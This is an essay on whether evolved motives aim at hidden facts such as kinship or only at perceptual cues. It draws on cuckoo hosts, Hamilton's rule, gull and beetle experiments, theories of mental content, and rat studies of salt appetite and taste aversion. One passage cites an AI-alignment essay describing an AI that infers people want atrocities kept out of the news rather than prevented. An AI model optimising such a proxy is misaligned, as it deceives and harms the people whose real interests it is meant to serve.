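# Do any evolved motivations target hidden facts rather than perceptual cues?

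## What it means to care about a fact that cannot be perceived

The common cuckoo leaves other birds to raise its young. A female lays one egg in the nest of a smaller bird, often a reed warbler, and removes one of the host's eggs. Her chick hatches first and, a few hours later, still naked and blind, pushes the remaining eggs and any chicks out of the nest. The warblers then feed it for about 20 days in the nest and for two more weeks after it leaves, even as it grows to six times their weight. None of their own young survive, so Davies (1999), in *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts*, puts the warblers' payoff from accepting the egg at zero.

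The warblers can see the chick's mouth and hear its calls, but they cannot perceive that it hatched from another bird's egg. This is a *hidden state*, a fact about the world that the senses do not register directly. A *cue* is something the senses do register that tends to go with a hidden state. For example, a chick's presence in a warbler's nest is a cue that the chick is the warbler's own, because it usually is. Much of what determines whether an animal leaves descendants is hidden, including who fathered a chick and whether a nestmate is a full sibling. A *motivation* is an internal state that drives behaviour towards or away from some outcome. It is an open question whether any evolved motivation targets a hidden state or whether all of them target only cues.

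### Selection, fitness and Hamilton's rule

Natural selection is the spread or loss of heritable differences according to how well their bearers reproduce. *Biological Altruism* (2003), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, measures an organism's *fitness* by its expected number of offspring. On that measure alone, it is hard to see why any animal would help another to its own detriment, unless the other is its child. The biologist W. D. Hamilton saw that parental care works because a child has a one-half chance of carrying a copy of any given gene in its parent. An animal's full sibling has the same chance of carrying a copy of any given gene in that animal, so a gene that leads its bearer to help siblings can spread for the same reason.

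*The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I* (Hamilton, 1964) extended this into a wider measure, *inclusive fitness*. An individual's inclusive fitness is its own reproduction, excluding the effects of help or harm from its neighbours, plus its effects on those neighbours' reproduction, each multiplied by the coefficient of relationship: one for a clone, one-half for a full sibling, one-quarter for a half-sibling, one-eighth for a cousin, and so on down to zero.

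The condition for a gene to spread is known as Hamilton's rule. In the form that *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution* gives, selection favours a gene for a social behaviour when

*rb* − *c* > 0,

where *c* is the fitness cost to the individual that performs the behaviour, *b* is the fitness benefit to the recipient, and *r* is the genetic relatedness between the two. A simple case shows why. Suppose a rare gene leads its bearer to give up *c* offspring so that a full sibling can raise *b* more. Each lost offspring would have carried the gene with probability one-half. The sibling carries it with probability one-half, so each of the sibling's extra offspring carries it with probability one-quarter. The gene comes out ahead if *b*/4 is more than *c*/2, which is to say if ½*b* > *c*.

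Researchers can measure the terms of the rule in the field. In long-tailed tits, some adults help to rear another pair's brood, and *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits* gives the relatedness of helper to brood as 0.16. An average brood has 8.9 nestlings, a fraction 0.53 of them male, and one helper raises the rate at which the males join the breeding population by 0.062. That makes about 0.29 extra males, or 0.047 after weighting by relatedness. Helping also lowers the helper's own survival rate by 0.23, a loss of about 0.029 in the same units. Because *rb* (0.047) exceeds *c* (0.029), selection favours helping.

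That sum does not depend on what the helper knows. The *r* in it is a population statistic that no tit can perceive. *The inclusive fitness controversy* points out that, in the rule's most general version, *r* can be above zero even between animals that are not kin in the ordinary sense, as long as they share the relevant genes more often than expected by chance.

### Why a trait evolved and what drives the animal

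The helper need not be trying to spread its genes. Hamilton wrote only that each organism "appears to be attempting to maximize its inclusive fitness". Biologists distinguish evolutionary explanations, which cover how a trait affected reproduction and what its history was, from immediate (or "proximate") explanations, which cover how the trait works in a living individual and how it develops there. Nesse (2018), in *Tinbergen's four questions*, uses fever as an example. The immediate explanation describes the mechanisms that detect the relevant cues and adjust body temperature, while the evolutionary one describes the advantage of being able to run a fever and the history of those mechanisms.

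Ernst Mayr, who drew the distinction, illustrated it with a warbler that left his New Hampshire porch for the south on the night of August 25th. *Neo-Darwinists and Neo-Aristotelians* sets out Mayr's explanation that the bird left because ancestors with the same heritable behaviour had reproduced successfully. This explanation doesn't require the bird to have any goal, let alone the goal of reproducing.

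Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, trace a whole style of evolutionary research to neglecting this point. They argue that because selection looks a little like goal-seeking, people come to treat evolution's "goal" as the organism's own. They accept that animals have goals, and that some psychological mechanisms work by feedback, adjusting behaviour until a state of the world that the mechanism represents comes about. But they object to treating fitness as one of those represented states. The LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* makes the same argument using taste. If taste buds adjusted to maximise fitness, people on a diet with too many calories and too few micronutrients would start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful.

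This counts heavily against the idea that animals want fitness itself, but not against the idea that they want less remote hidden states. Nothing Tooby and Cosmides say rules out a mechanism that represents a state of the world, such as "this chick is mine", and steers towards it. Knowing why parental care evolved cannot tell us whether any mechanism does this, because that is a question about immediate causes.

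### The puzzle

Selection depends on the facts. A warbler with a cuckoo chick in its nest passes on no genes through that nest, whatever it believes about the chick. But an animal's behaviour can depend only on information that reaches it. How, then, could selection produce behaviour that fits a fact the animal cannot perceive?

In 1977 the anthropologist Marshall Sahlins argued that the theory of kin selection had a serious defect, because it did not explain how animals could work out that *r* between first cousins is one-eighth when even many human languages have no words for fractions. Dawkins (1979) answered in *Twelve Misunderstandings of Kin Selection* that a snail grows its shell in a logarithmic spiral without calculating logarithms. Selection preserves whatever nervous system produces good enough behaviour often enough. A bird that follows the rule "feed anything that squawks inside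 your nest" will mostly feed its own young, without any notion of kinship. Hamilton had already made the general point in 1964, in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. II*, that selection favours genes that make behaviour depend on factors that correlate with relationship.

The value of a cue depends on how well it tracks relatedness. Suppose a young bird meets full siblings and half-siblings equally often, and can give either a benefit of 3 units by giving up 1 itself. Helping a full sibling yields ½ × 3 − 1 = +0.5, while helping a half-sibling yields ¼ × 3 − 1 = −0.25. If the bird can't tell them apart, a gene for helping everyone still spreads, because the average is +0.125 per meeting. With a perfect cue, the bird could help only full siblings and gain 0.25 per meeting. A cue that is right four times in five gives 0.175. Selection therefore favours attention to the cue, even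 though relatedness determines whether helping is a gain or a loss. Unless the cue is perfect, a bird that relies on it will still help some half-siblings at a net loss to its genes.

In *The Selfish Gene*, Dawkins concludes that how closely two animals are related may matter less to the evolution of altruism than how well they can judge their relatedness (quoted in Quotables, 2018). An animal is as closely related to its full siblings as to its children, but it can usually be surer who its children are, which may partly explain why parental care is so much more common than devotion between siblings.

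Selection can also adjust when an animal uses a cue. Hamilton reports that when Niko Tinbergen put strange chicks among the broods of herring gulls, the gulls accepted them for the first two or three days after hatching but drove them away by the end of the first week, about when chicks begin to wander between nests. Sooty terns, which nest on the ground, learn to recognise their young within four days, whereas noddies, which nest in trees, do not recognise theirs at any age. Discrimination appears roughly where mistakes would otherwise be common. Hamilton admitted that other observations fit less well, such as the eagerness of emperor penguins to foster another chick after losing their own.

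### Two senses of "hidden"

Parentage and kinship are hidden, but they leave traces. An egg of the wrong colour, for example, is a sign that a cuckoo has visited the nest. Present conditions can also indicate what is likely to happen later. Hamilton compares social discrimination to a seed that germinates only after a freeze followed by warmth and moisture, which together make it likely that a seedling will survive. Animals and seeds can use such signs to respond to states of the world that they do not sense.

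Other facts leave no trace that ever reaches the animal, and no behaviour can evolve to vary with them, however important they are. Behaviour is a function of everything that reaches the animal (*I*), perhaps with some randomness added. Genes can alter this function, and selection favours functions that did well, on average, across the combinations of *I* and the hidden state (*H*) that the animal's ancestors met. If *I* is statistically independent of *H*, no function of *I* can fit behaviour to *H* better than a response that ignores *H*.

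Parents cannot perceive how their children fare after the parents die, though this strongly affects whether the parents' genes survive. Selection cannot favour parents for responding to the outcome itself, because they are dead by then, but it can favour those who act during their lives on signs of what is coming, for example by saving food or finding allies for a sickly child.

Yet people do care how things turn out. *The Pointers Problem*, an essay on AI alignment, gives further examples. Someone may hope that a person who went missing ten years ago is living a happy life, and may never find out. Someone may value the happiness of people they will never meet or even think about. The evidence for this is introspective, and as the essay points out, a person's choices cannot reveal how much they value a stranger's happiness if those choices have no effect on it. Still, it is hard to explain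 why people make wills or worry about their grandchildren's old age without supposing that they care about facts beyond their own experience. If they do, selection cannot have tuned their concern to those particular facts, so the concern must come from some more general ability.

If a motive can target a hidden fact, it most likely does so through the brain's *world model*, a learned account of what exists and how it behaves, including things beyond present sensation. A world model contains *latent variables*, quantities that the brain infers and never observes directly. Another person's happiness is a latent variable, and strictly speaking a tree is too, since the eye receives only light. A person's world model can include a granddaughter in middle age, decades after the person's own death, and a motive might in principle attach to her. It is much less clear how that would happen. Brains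 learn partly through *reward*, a signal that strengthens whatever behaviour or thought preceded it, and reward too can depend only on information that the body has.

The same question matters in practice to AI researchers, because AI systems are trained on measurements, but people want them to care about what those measurements are supposed to measure. *The Pointers Problem* describes an AI that asks people to rank pictures of possible worlds and concludes from the rankings that they mostly want mass killings to stay out of the news.

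### Three candidate answers

The simplest answer is that motives target perceptual cues. On this view, the warbler's urge to feed is directed only at a begging chick in the nest, and Dawkins's rule about squawking things describes it almost completely. Kinship explains why the urge evolved but is not part of its target, so the right sights and sounds are enough to satisfy it fully.

A second answer is that the brain combines cues into an internal *estimate* of the hidden state, and the motive responds to that estimate. Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007), in *The architecture of human kin detection*, propose such an estimate for human siblings. Nobody can perceive relatedness directly, so they argue that the brain computes a "kinship index" for each familiar person, which regulates both willingness to help that person and sexual aversion towards them. An estimate gives an animal more flexibility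 than a fixed response to a cue, because one piece of evidence can override another and several motives can use the same estimate. But on this answer, a high kinship index is enough to produce the motive, whatever made the index high.

Alternatively, motives may be about the fact itself. A *reality-directed goal* is met only if the world is a certain way, however it appears to the agent. *The Pointers Problem* claims that human values work this way, since an AI that tricked someone into thinking things were great would not have made them great.

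An animal whose goal is a fact about the world can still be fooled, because it has to act on estimates and some of them will be wrong. A warbler that wanted only its own offspring to thrive might feed a cuckoo by mistake. Success doesn't show what an animal wants either, because ordinarily the surest way to get the cues, or to raise the estimate, is to bring about the fact. The possible goals lead to different choices when an agent can change its estimate without changing the world. Suppose a mother whose child is in danger has to choose between a pill that will leave her certain the child is safe and a rescue attempt whose outcome she will never learn. She should take the pill if she is motivated by her own estimate and understands what the pill does, but she has no reason to take it if she is motivated by the child's safety.

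## How to test what a motivation is aimed at

Herring gull chicks beg by pecking at a red patch on the lower half of their parent's yellow bill, which leads the parent to regurgitate food. To find out what triggers the pecking, Niko Tinbergen showed young chicks cardboard models of gull heads with patches of various colours in various positions. In his original data, the chicks pecked at black more than red. He attributed this to having shown the red-patched model more often than the others, and adjusted his figures. Later accounts often report that the chicks preferred red. Carel ten Cate and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2009, according to Machteld (2013). The chicks did prefer red when they saw every model equally often, but they tired of the red-patched model when they saw it more than the rest.

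Tinbergen and Perdeck also found that chicks peck faster at a thin red rod with three white stripes near its tip than at a parent's bill. An artificial object that draws a stronger response than the natural thing is called a *supernormal stimulus*. The Scientist's *Supernormal Stimuli* describes others that Tinbergen tried. Birds that lay small, pale blue eggs preferred to sit on giant, bright blue plaster ones with black polka dots, and mother birds preferred to feed a fake beak on a stick if it was wider and redder than a real chick's. The effect varies between species. In *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks*, Hailman found that an extremely long, thin bill did not draw a stronger response than an ordinary one.

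These results seem to show that the birds want a colour or a shape, whether or not it comes with a parent, egg or chick. But it isn't certain what the striped rod imitates. Tinbergen and Perdeck thought it resembled a parent's bill from below. Ross-Smith (2009), in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, tested this on 31 chicks from an incubator and found little support for it. The test compared the rod with card models of an adult's head from the side and from underneath. There was some evidence that chicks choose food that is red, thin or striped, as worms can be. In an earlier experiment by Conover and Miller, chicks called to realistic heads but were nearly silent in front of rods, even while pecking at them vigorously. They may have taken the rods for food. Ross-Smith could not rule out that the preference is a by-product of the chicks' nervous system and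 has no use.

The mistake is clearer in jewel beetles. In September 1981, the entomologists Gwynne and Rentz found males trying to mate with discarded beer bottles near Dongara, Western Australia. According to Crew's *Australia's beer-loving jewel beetle*, males fly a metre or two above the ground, looking for the large, flightless females. The bottles were golden brown and dimpled, like the females. In *Beetles on the Bottle* (1983), Gwynne and Rentz suggested that the colour of the glass and the reflections from its bumps attracted the males. When they set out four bottles in the open, two attracted beetles within half an hour, and six males mounted the bottles in all. KUNC's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013) quotes their remark that the beetles "did not leave unless displaced by us". One held on while ants bit his genitals. Wine bottles of a different brown attracted none,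 according to Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize WINNER*. The trial was too small to separate the effect of colour from that of the bumps, but nothing the males sensed during prolonged contact with the glass made them stop.

### Why a fooled animal proves little

Two accounts both predict that the male beetle will mount the bottle. Any large, shiny, dimpled brown thing may fully satisfy his urge. Or he may have an urge to mate with a female, with a shiny, dimpled brown surface as the only evidence of a female that his nervous system can use.

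*A teleofunctional account of evolutionary mismatch* favours the second kind of description. Animals recognise mates or prey by features that mates or prey used to have, so when the environment changes, an animal can represent something as a mate when it is not one. On this view, the beetle is mistaken because his internal state is about females.

An animal's error rate is a poor guide to what its motive is aimed at, because the rate depends heavily on how much harm its errors do and how often each situation arises. Even an animal that is wrong most of the time may be responding to something real. Cockroaches run from gusts of air, such as the one a striking toad makes. Suppose, using figures from Autzen's *Error management, reliability and cognitive evolution* (2017), that a predator is present on 1% of occasions, and that the cockroach runs on 90% of those occasions and on 5% of the others.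 In 1,000 occasions it will run from nine of the ten predators and about 50 times from nothing, so about 85% of its escapes will be false alarms. Selection can still favour running, because death is far worse than a wasted sprint. Mating mistakes also do male beetles little harm, since sperm takes little energy to produce, as Live Science's *Why Beetles Have Sex with Beer Bottles* explains.

### The frog and the fly

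Philosophers have argued over the same ambiguity, often using the example of a frog. The frog darts out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving, which in the wild is usually an insect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* sets out two rival accounts of what the state in the frog's visual system represents, both based on natural selection.

Ruth Millikan looks at the system that uses the state, here the machinery for catching prey. That machinery helped ancestral frogs only when there was something nutritious where the tongue landed, so Millikan holds that the state represents frog food. A frog that snaps at a lead pellet has misrepresented it. Karen Neander looks instead at the system that produces the state. A frog's visual system responds to size, darkness and movement. It has never been able to respond to nutritional value, so selection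 cannot have favoured it for doing so. Neander concludes that the state represents something small, dark and moving, so the frog has represented the pellet correctly. It would misrepresent an experimenter's hand if, say, brain damage made it snap at one.

Jerry Fodor objected that selection cannot determine whether a frog's snap is aimed at flies or at small, dark, moving things. If the two always went together in the frog's habitat, snapping at one was as useful as snapping at the other. The standard reply is that selection depends on causes. Hearts spread because they pump blood, not because they thump, though they always do both. But this doesn't settle the frog's case, because both descriptions pick out a cause of survival. Detecting small, dark, moving things helped frogs to swallow something nutritious, and that helped them to survive.

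Paul Pietroski illustrated the dispute with imaginary animals called kimu. The kimu are colour-blind, but a mutation gives some of them a sensation of red, which they enjoy. Every morning these mutants climb the nearest hill to see the red of the sunrise or of some flowers, and so avoid the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spreads for that reason alone. On Millikan's theory, the new state represents a place with fewer snorf, and she accepts this consequence. Pietroski thinks the kimu simply like red. He points out that they would also approach a red flag planted among the snorf, though Millikan can reply that the flag would have deceived the kimu.

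The two sides agree about the history of the kimu and the frog and predict the same behaviour from them, but disagree about how to describe them. Papineau (2004), in *Friendly Thoughts on the Evolution of Cognition*, takes the male sex drive to aim at impregnation, because that is the whole point of male sexual activity. By this standard the jewel beetle aims at fertilising eggs, and almost every evolved motive aims at some hidden state. Experiments can distinguish a beetle that would leave the bottle if it had better evidence from one that would stay whatever the evidence, but this standard cannot.

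### One cue or many

*The Natural History of Desire* (Spurrett, 2015) sets out in detail a useful distinction drawn by the philosopher Kim Sterelny. In a *detection system*, a single cue triggers a particular response, as a gust of air triggers a cockroach's escape. This works well in what Sterelny calls a transparent environment, where the cue reliably goes with whatever matters to the animal. It works less well when the cue is less reliable, and worst in a hostile environment, where other organisms benefit from sending false signals. For example, some predators copy the flashes that fireflies use to find mates, and eat the fireflies that come.

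Sterelny argues that selection can then favour *robust tracking*, in which a response depends on several cues together. His example is the reed warbler, which responds to an egg's size, colour, shape and time of appearance, and to whether a cuckoo has recently been near the nest. A cuckoo has to get more things right to fool a bird like this. Sterelny expects selection to favour robust tracking only if better discrimination is possible and its benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

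Robust tracking concerns what an animal can detect, and Sterelny declined to extend the argument to what it wants. He reasoned that signals about the body's needs come from inside the body, where no part gains by deceiving another, so a sensation of thirst can make an animal drink without the animal representing drinks as a goal. Spurrett replies that internal signals have limits too, and that an animal with sophisticated beliefs could benefit from tracking the value of different outcomes. Even if Spurrett is right, a warbler that uses five cues to spot a foreign egg might want only to be rid of an egg with the wrong combination of cues.

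### Four tests

Experiments can narrow the possibilities in at least four ways, labelled here as swap, news, search and counterfeit, though these are not established terms. In an imaginary case that illustrates all four, a hospital accidentally swaps two newborn boys, and a mother takes home Tom, another couple's son. Her biological son grows up in a different town. The question is whether her parental motives are aimed at biological parenthood.

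In the *swap test*, an experimenter changes the fact while keeping the cues the same, or the reverse, and checks whether behaviour follows the fact or the cues. The hospital swap was one such test. The mother feeds and comforts Tom just as she would have her biological son, so her behaviour follows the cues. But she had no information that could have led her to act differently. If every cue stays the same, all subjects fail, whatever they want. A pass therefore shows that the subject received and used some information about the fact, while a failure shows only that it had no such information or did not use it. The advantage of the swap test is that any animal can take it. By disguising one cue at a time, an experimenter can also find out which cues matter. The usual confounds are a cue the experimenter has overlooked, such as a smell, and a mistake about what the substitute imitates, as with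 the gull chicks' rod.

The *news test* changes what the subject believes about the fact while keeping what the subject perceives the same. Suppose that when Tom is six, the hospital calls his mother to admit that it switched him with another boy at birth. Tom looks and sounds the same as before. If she now badly wants to know whether the other boy is well, that motive passes the test, because it responds to her belief about parentage and not to anything she perceives in either child. She may also love Tom as much as ever. That love would fail the test, which suggests that it is for Tom himself, whoever his biological parents are.

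A failure can also mean that the subject did not understand or believe the news. People are the best subjects because they can be told about almost anything. A warbler that sees a cuckoo gets news of a kind, even if its eggs look the same as before, but it may simply have evolved to respond to that sight. With people, the main confound is that news has other consequences. The mother might look for her biological son because her relatives expect it, or because she fears that a court will take Tom away. Private news with no practical consequences allows a cleaner test.

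The *search test* checks whether the subject will give something up to find out the fact. Suppose that, before the hospital calls, the mother notices that Tom's blood group is unlikely given hers and the father's, and she considers paying for a DNA test. If she wanted only the usual cues, she would have no reason to pay, since she already has Tom's company. If she wanted only to be confident that Tom is her son, she would have no reason to pay either, because she shouldn't expect the test to raise her confidence on average. Say she is 90% sure that Tom is her biological son, and the test is perfectly accurate. She has a 90% chance of becoming certain that he is and a 10% chance of becoming certain that he isn't, so her average confidence afterwards will be 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, the same as before. But if she cares about the boy she gave birth to, the answer could matter a great deal, because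 if he isn't Tom, she could go and look for him.

A pass therefore suggests that the subject cares about the fact or something connected with it. Common confounds are curiosity and a dislike of doubt, which can make certainty attractive even when average confidence stays the same. What the mother does with the answer often reveals more than whether she pays for it. A failure is only weak evidence that the fact doesn't matter to her, because she may already feel sure, dread the result or be unable to pay. Many animals can take a version of the search test, since a closer look takes time and energy, but the inspection may be an automatic response to a cue.

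In the *counterfeit test*, the experimenter offers the usual cues to a subject who knows the fact is missing. After the phone call, someone offers the mother regular letters and photographs made to look as if they come from her biological son, and admits that they are all fakes. The cues are enough for her if she would value the fakes as much as real ones, but not if she turns them down. This test is mostly for people, because the experimenter has to establish that the subject knows the truth, which is impossible with the beetle on the bottle. The best-known example is the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that would give its user convincing experiences of a life they were not living.

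Acceptance of a substitute is hard to interpret because one object can serve several motives. A widower may find recordings of his wife's voice comforting, but that doesn't show that her voice was all he wanted. A refusal can also mislead if the subject is embarrassed to accept a fake or wants to look sincere.

### Is a belief only another cue?

The mother's belief is an estimate that any relevant evidence can revise, while the beetle's response is tied to a fixed list of inputs. A sceptic could object that the mother is still following cues, because the phone call was a sound that changed her brain and her behaviour, just as the sight of brown glass changed the beetle's behaviour. On this view, her belief is only a more complicated cue, and the news test shows nothing new. The sceptic is right that beliefs about hidden states depend on what reaches the senses, but that doesn't tie them to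 a fixed list of inputs.

Fred Dretske ran into this problem when he looked for simple cases of misrepresentation. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that guide them down into mud with little oxygen, where they can survive. A bar magnet nearby can lead them up to their deaths. Dretske could see no way to decide whether the magnet has misled them about oxygen or they have correctly followed the local magnetic field. Being able to detect light as well would not settle the question, because the bacteria might then be tracking "magnetic north or dim light". In 1986 he proposed that a creature that represents a particular fact must be able to learn any number of new ways to detect it. He later dropped this requirement for representation in general, but kept it for the kind that can explain behaviour.

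The mother meets this standard. A nurse's confession could change her mind about Tom's parentage, and so could a DNA result or a letter that a friend has to translate for her. These look and sound nothing alike, and her ancestors never saw a DNA result, but all of them are evidence about who Tom's parents are. Evidence can also cancel other evidence. If the caller turns out to be a hoaxer, the call loses its effect, though the words she heard are the same. A warbler, by contrast, might combine five cues and still be unable to learn from a sixth. Even an estimate can have a fixed list of inputs, as may be true of the kinship index that Lieberman and colleagues propose for human siblings. Experimenters can test for the difference by presenting a new kind of evidence or by discrediting a kind that the subject already uses.

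Barry Loewer pointed out that Dretske's proposal faces a difficulty because learning ends at death, so every creature's list of inputs is finite. One could reply that what counts is what the creature could have learned, though Loewer was unsure whether this works. In practice, an experimenter doesn't need an infinite list. If a subject responds correctly the first time it meets a new kind of evidence, and that evidence does not merely resemble the old, then neither evolution nor past training can have given the subject a fixed list that includes it.

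Papineau suggests that another sign of a belief-like state is that it can serve many different motives. The sight of a fruit tree may lead an animal to shelter under it when hot and climb it when hungry. Frogs seem to lack this flexibility. They use separate visual pathways for catching prey, avoiding obstacles and escaping threats, and brain damage can disrupt one of these abilities without affecting the others. By contrast, the mother's belief about Tom could lead her to correct his medical records, call a lawyer and start looking for another boy.

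This answers the claim that she responds only to cues, but it leaves open whether she cares about the fact or about her own estimate of it. The fake letters cannot settle this because she knows they are fake. They would not change her estimate, so she would have reason to refuse them in either case. A better test would offer to change her estimate, like the pill that leaves a mother certain her child is safe. Suppose a treatment could make her forget the phone call and believe that both boys went home with their biological parents. She might accept it to escape her distress even if she cares about her biological son, so accepting would prove little. Refusing it and living with the distress would be much stronger evidence that she cares about him and not only about what she believes.

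## Nutrients and poisons: hidden facts that the body registers later

A rat cannot perceive that its food lacks thiamine (vitamin B1), but it will fall ill after a few weeks of eating it. A poison may make it ill within an hour. Nutrient shortages and poisons should be among the easiest hidden facts for a motivation to target, because the animal that chose the food suffers the consequences, usually while it can still choose differently next time. How a rat copes with a shortage depends largely on whether it can taste the missing nutrient.

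### Salt

Land animals constantly lose sodium in their urine, and most plants contain little of it. *Neurobehavioral Mechanisms of Sodium Appetite* (Rowland, 2023) reports that a sodium-deficient rat strongly prefers food that is 8% salt, which other rats avoid, but rejects potassium. Two hormones that respond to sodium loss, angiotensin II and aldosterone, are central to producing this appetite. It also depends on taste, since a drug that blocks the tongue's sodium receptors weakens or abolishes it.

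Rats don't have to learn that salt cures the shortage. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, trained 12 rats with a solution about three times as salty as seawater. Rats usually refuse to drink anything that salty, so the researchers delivered it into their mouths through a tube. Before each dose, a metal lever slid out of the wall and a sound played. A different lever came before sugar water, and a third was followed by nothing. The rats soon learned to turn away from the salt lever, and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

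After at least 50 of these pairings, the experimenters injected the rats with a diuretic, which flushes sodium out of the body, and a hormone that acts like aldosterone. The rats had never been short of sodium before. The next day, the salt lever appeared without salt. The rats approached it the first time they saw it, then sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. They treated the other two levers as they always had. Once their sodium was back to normal, the rats were much less drawn to the salt lever, although they had not tasted the strong solution since the test day.

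The rats had only ever found that solution disgusting, so past reward cannot explain why they approached the lever. Robinson and Berridge think that the rats remembered the lever's link with saltiness, and that their bodily state gave saltiness a new value. They use a model from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009), which in simplified form adds log *κ* to a cue's learned value, where *κ* depends on the animal's current state. During training *κ* is 1, so log *κ* is zero and the cue keeps its learned value. If a cue has a learned value of −2 and *κ* rises to 100, its value becomes −2 + 4.6 = 2.6, so the repellent cue becomes attractive. This calculation doesn't explain why the sugar lever's appeal stayed the same. The rats must also have remembered which lever went with which taste.

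This does not establish that the rats want sodium itself and take the lever as evidence of where to find some. Zhang and colleagues note that depleted rats will also seek out and drink a sour or bitter liquid that once came mixed with salt, even when it no longer contains any. In some other experiments, salt-hungry rats did not turn to actions that had previously produced salt until they had tasted salt again while salt-hungry. They would not have needed that taste if they had wanted sodium and known how to get it.

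Rowland describes an experiment by Wolf, Schulkin and Simson that comes close to a swap test. They gave depleted rats enough salt solution to make up their losses, either by mouth or through a tube into the stomach, and later offered them a salty drink. Rats that had received no salt drank about 5 ml. Those that had tasted their dose drank about 2 ml, however long they had waited. Those that had received it through the tube drank about 3 ml if they were offered the drink within four hours, and the untasted dose took 16 hours to become nearly as effective as the tasted one. So sodium reduces the appetite even if the rat never tastes it, but it works better and sooner if the rat does. The difference is starker in the neurons that drive the appetite. According to *Signal Transduction of Mineralocorticoid and Angiotensin II Receptors in the Central Control*, activity in these neurons subsides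 when a depleted animal tastes sodium but not when the sodium goes straight into its stomach.

This motive is best described as an appetite for the taste of salt whose strength depends on an internal estimate of the body's sodium. The estimate can also be wrong, as when Fluharty and Epstein produced the appetite in 1983 by infusing angiotensin II into rats' brains.

### Thiamine

Rats have no comparable innate appetite for the taste of thiamine, yet deficient rats often end up eating food that contains it. In 1966, Rodgers and the psychologist Paul Rozin raised rats on a diet without thiamine and then offered them a new food, which the deficient rats preferred. Rozin suggested the following year that rats develop an aversion to whatever they were eating as they became deficient, and that this aversion could explain all their choices. A wild rat that gives up one food and tries others has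 a fair chance of finding the vitamin without being able to recognise it.

The aversion alone would make rats turn to new food, even if they were not searching for the missing nutrient, so this behaviour is not enough to pass the search test. Gietzen and Nicolaidis found that rats short of protein, or of a single essential amino acid, also came to avoid their usual diet and turned to an unfamiliar one, even though the new diet was deficient too. Monotony may contribute as well. In *Preference for Novel Flavors in Adult Norway Rats (Rattus norvegicus)*, rats that had eaten one flavoured diet for three days ate relatively less of it over the next three days, when a second flavour was also available. This affected their choices as much as an aversion caused by poisoning did.

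Rats can also learn to like a flavour that accompanies recovery from a deficiency. Zahorik and Maier (1969), in *Appetitive conditioning with recovery from thiamine deficiency as the unconditioned stimulus*, gave rats thiamine-free food and water with a distinctive flavour, such as anise. After 20 days the rats were deficient and drinking about half as much as before. The experimenters then gave them water with a new flavour, such as vanilla, and injected them with thiamine after a few swallows. They did this four times, letting the rats become deficient again in between, and then offered a choice of three flavours. The rats drank more of the flavour paired with the injections than of the one they had drunk while becoming deficient or one they had never tasted.

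The rats received thiamine by injection, and none of the flavourings contained it, yet they preferred the flavour that had accompanied it. They still preferred that flavour after a week on ordinary food, when they were no longer deficient. It may have become attractive in its own right, but it was also the only flavour in their water that week, which gave them more time to associate it with getting better. In an earlier experiment by John Garcia and colleagues, the rats showed the preference only while they were deficient.

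### Which cues rats link to illness

For a rat to learn from illness, something must determine which of its recent experiences become unpleasant. In *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning*, Garcia and Koelling (1966) gave thirsty rats a spout that produced sweet water, a flash of light and a click whenever they licked it. The experimenters then shocked the feet of some rats and made others ill with X-rays. When they tested the taste separately from the light and click, the shocked rats avoided water accompanied by the light and click but not sweet water, while the rats that had been ill did the reverse.

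The crossed pattern rules out simpler explanations. The rats must have noticed the light, because they linked it to shock, and illness must have been a strong enough punishment, because it put them off the sweet taste. Garcia (1981), in *Tilting at the Paper Mills of Academe*, recalls that several journals rejected the paper. He and his colleagues then repeated the experiment with food pellets that differed in size or taste, and found the same pattern, with shock making rats avoid a size and illness making them avoid a taste. One objection was that a shock is brief and sharp, whereas nausea is drawn out. Other researchers varied the timing, intensity and location of the shock to make it more like illness, but this did not change which cues the rats avoided.

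The gap between eating and illness also mattered much less than theories of learning had assumed. Garcia found that delays of up to 30 minutes between a sweet drink and a nauseating drug hardly weakened the rats' aversion to the drink. When the injection was thiamine, the same delays hardly weakened their preference for it. In *Learned taste aversions in rats as a function of delay*, Green and Rachlin made rats ill by spinning them on a turntable. The rats then avoided a saccharin solution they had drunk as much as nine hours earlier, even though it had done them no harm. Over nine hours a rat sees and hears a great deal but eats only a few things, so if something it ate made it ill, a bias towards taste makes it far more likely to learn to avoid the right thing.

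A distinctive taste can help an animal learn to avoid other cues. An odour on its own becomes aversive only if illness follows quickly, and a delay of 30 minutes abolishes the effect. If a rat smells the odour together with a distinctive taste, a delay of two hours makes no difference. Garcia also describes hawks that ate a black mouse and then received a toxic injection. If the black mouse tasted like other mice, the hawks afterwards refused both black and white mice. If it tasted different, they retreated from the next black mouse on sight but readily ate white ones.

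### How a signal from the gut changes a flavour

Neuroscientists have traced part of the mechanism in mice. In *A neural mechanism for learning from delayed postingestive feedback*, Zimmerman, Bolkan and colleagues (2025) let mice drink sweetened grape Kool-Aid, which was new to some of them and familiar to others. Thirty minutes later, they injected the mice with lithium chloride to make them feel sick. Two days later, the mice that had been new to the flavour avoided it, while the others still preferred it to water. This difference makes sense if earlier safe drinks count as evidence that the flavour is harmless, though Garcia lists cases in which animals did learn to avoid familiar foods.

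In the central amygdala, a brain region involved in this kind of learning, the new flavour activated 34% of the recorded neurons, while water activated 11%. Nearly all of them became less active after the mice stopped drinking, so continued firing does not link the flavour to the later sickness. Instead, when the sickness began, hindbrain neurons that respond to it sent a signal to the amygdala, which reactivated the neurons for the new flavour. The neurons that were reactivated most strongly responded more to the flavour when the mice next tasted it. Fleming, Pauli and colleagues (2026) found in *A cholinergic eligibility trace facilitates amygdala plasticity in flavour avoidance learning* that some of the hindbrain neurons also release acetylcholine in the amygdala, both when an animal drinks something new and when it later feels ill. Acetylcholine makes the amygdala's neurons more responsive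 for long enough that it could help to link the drink to the illness.

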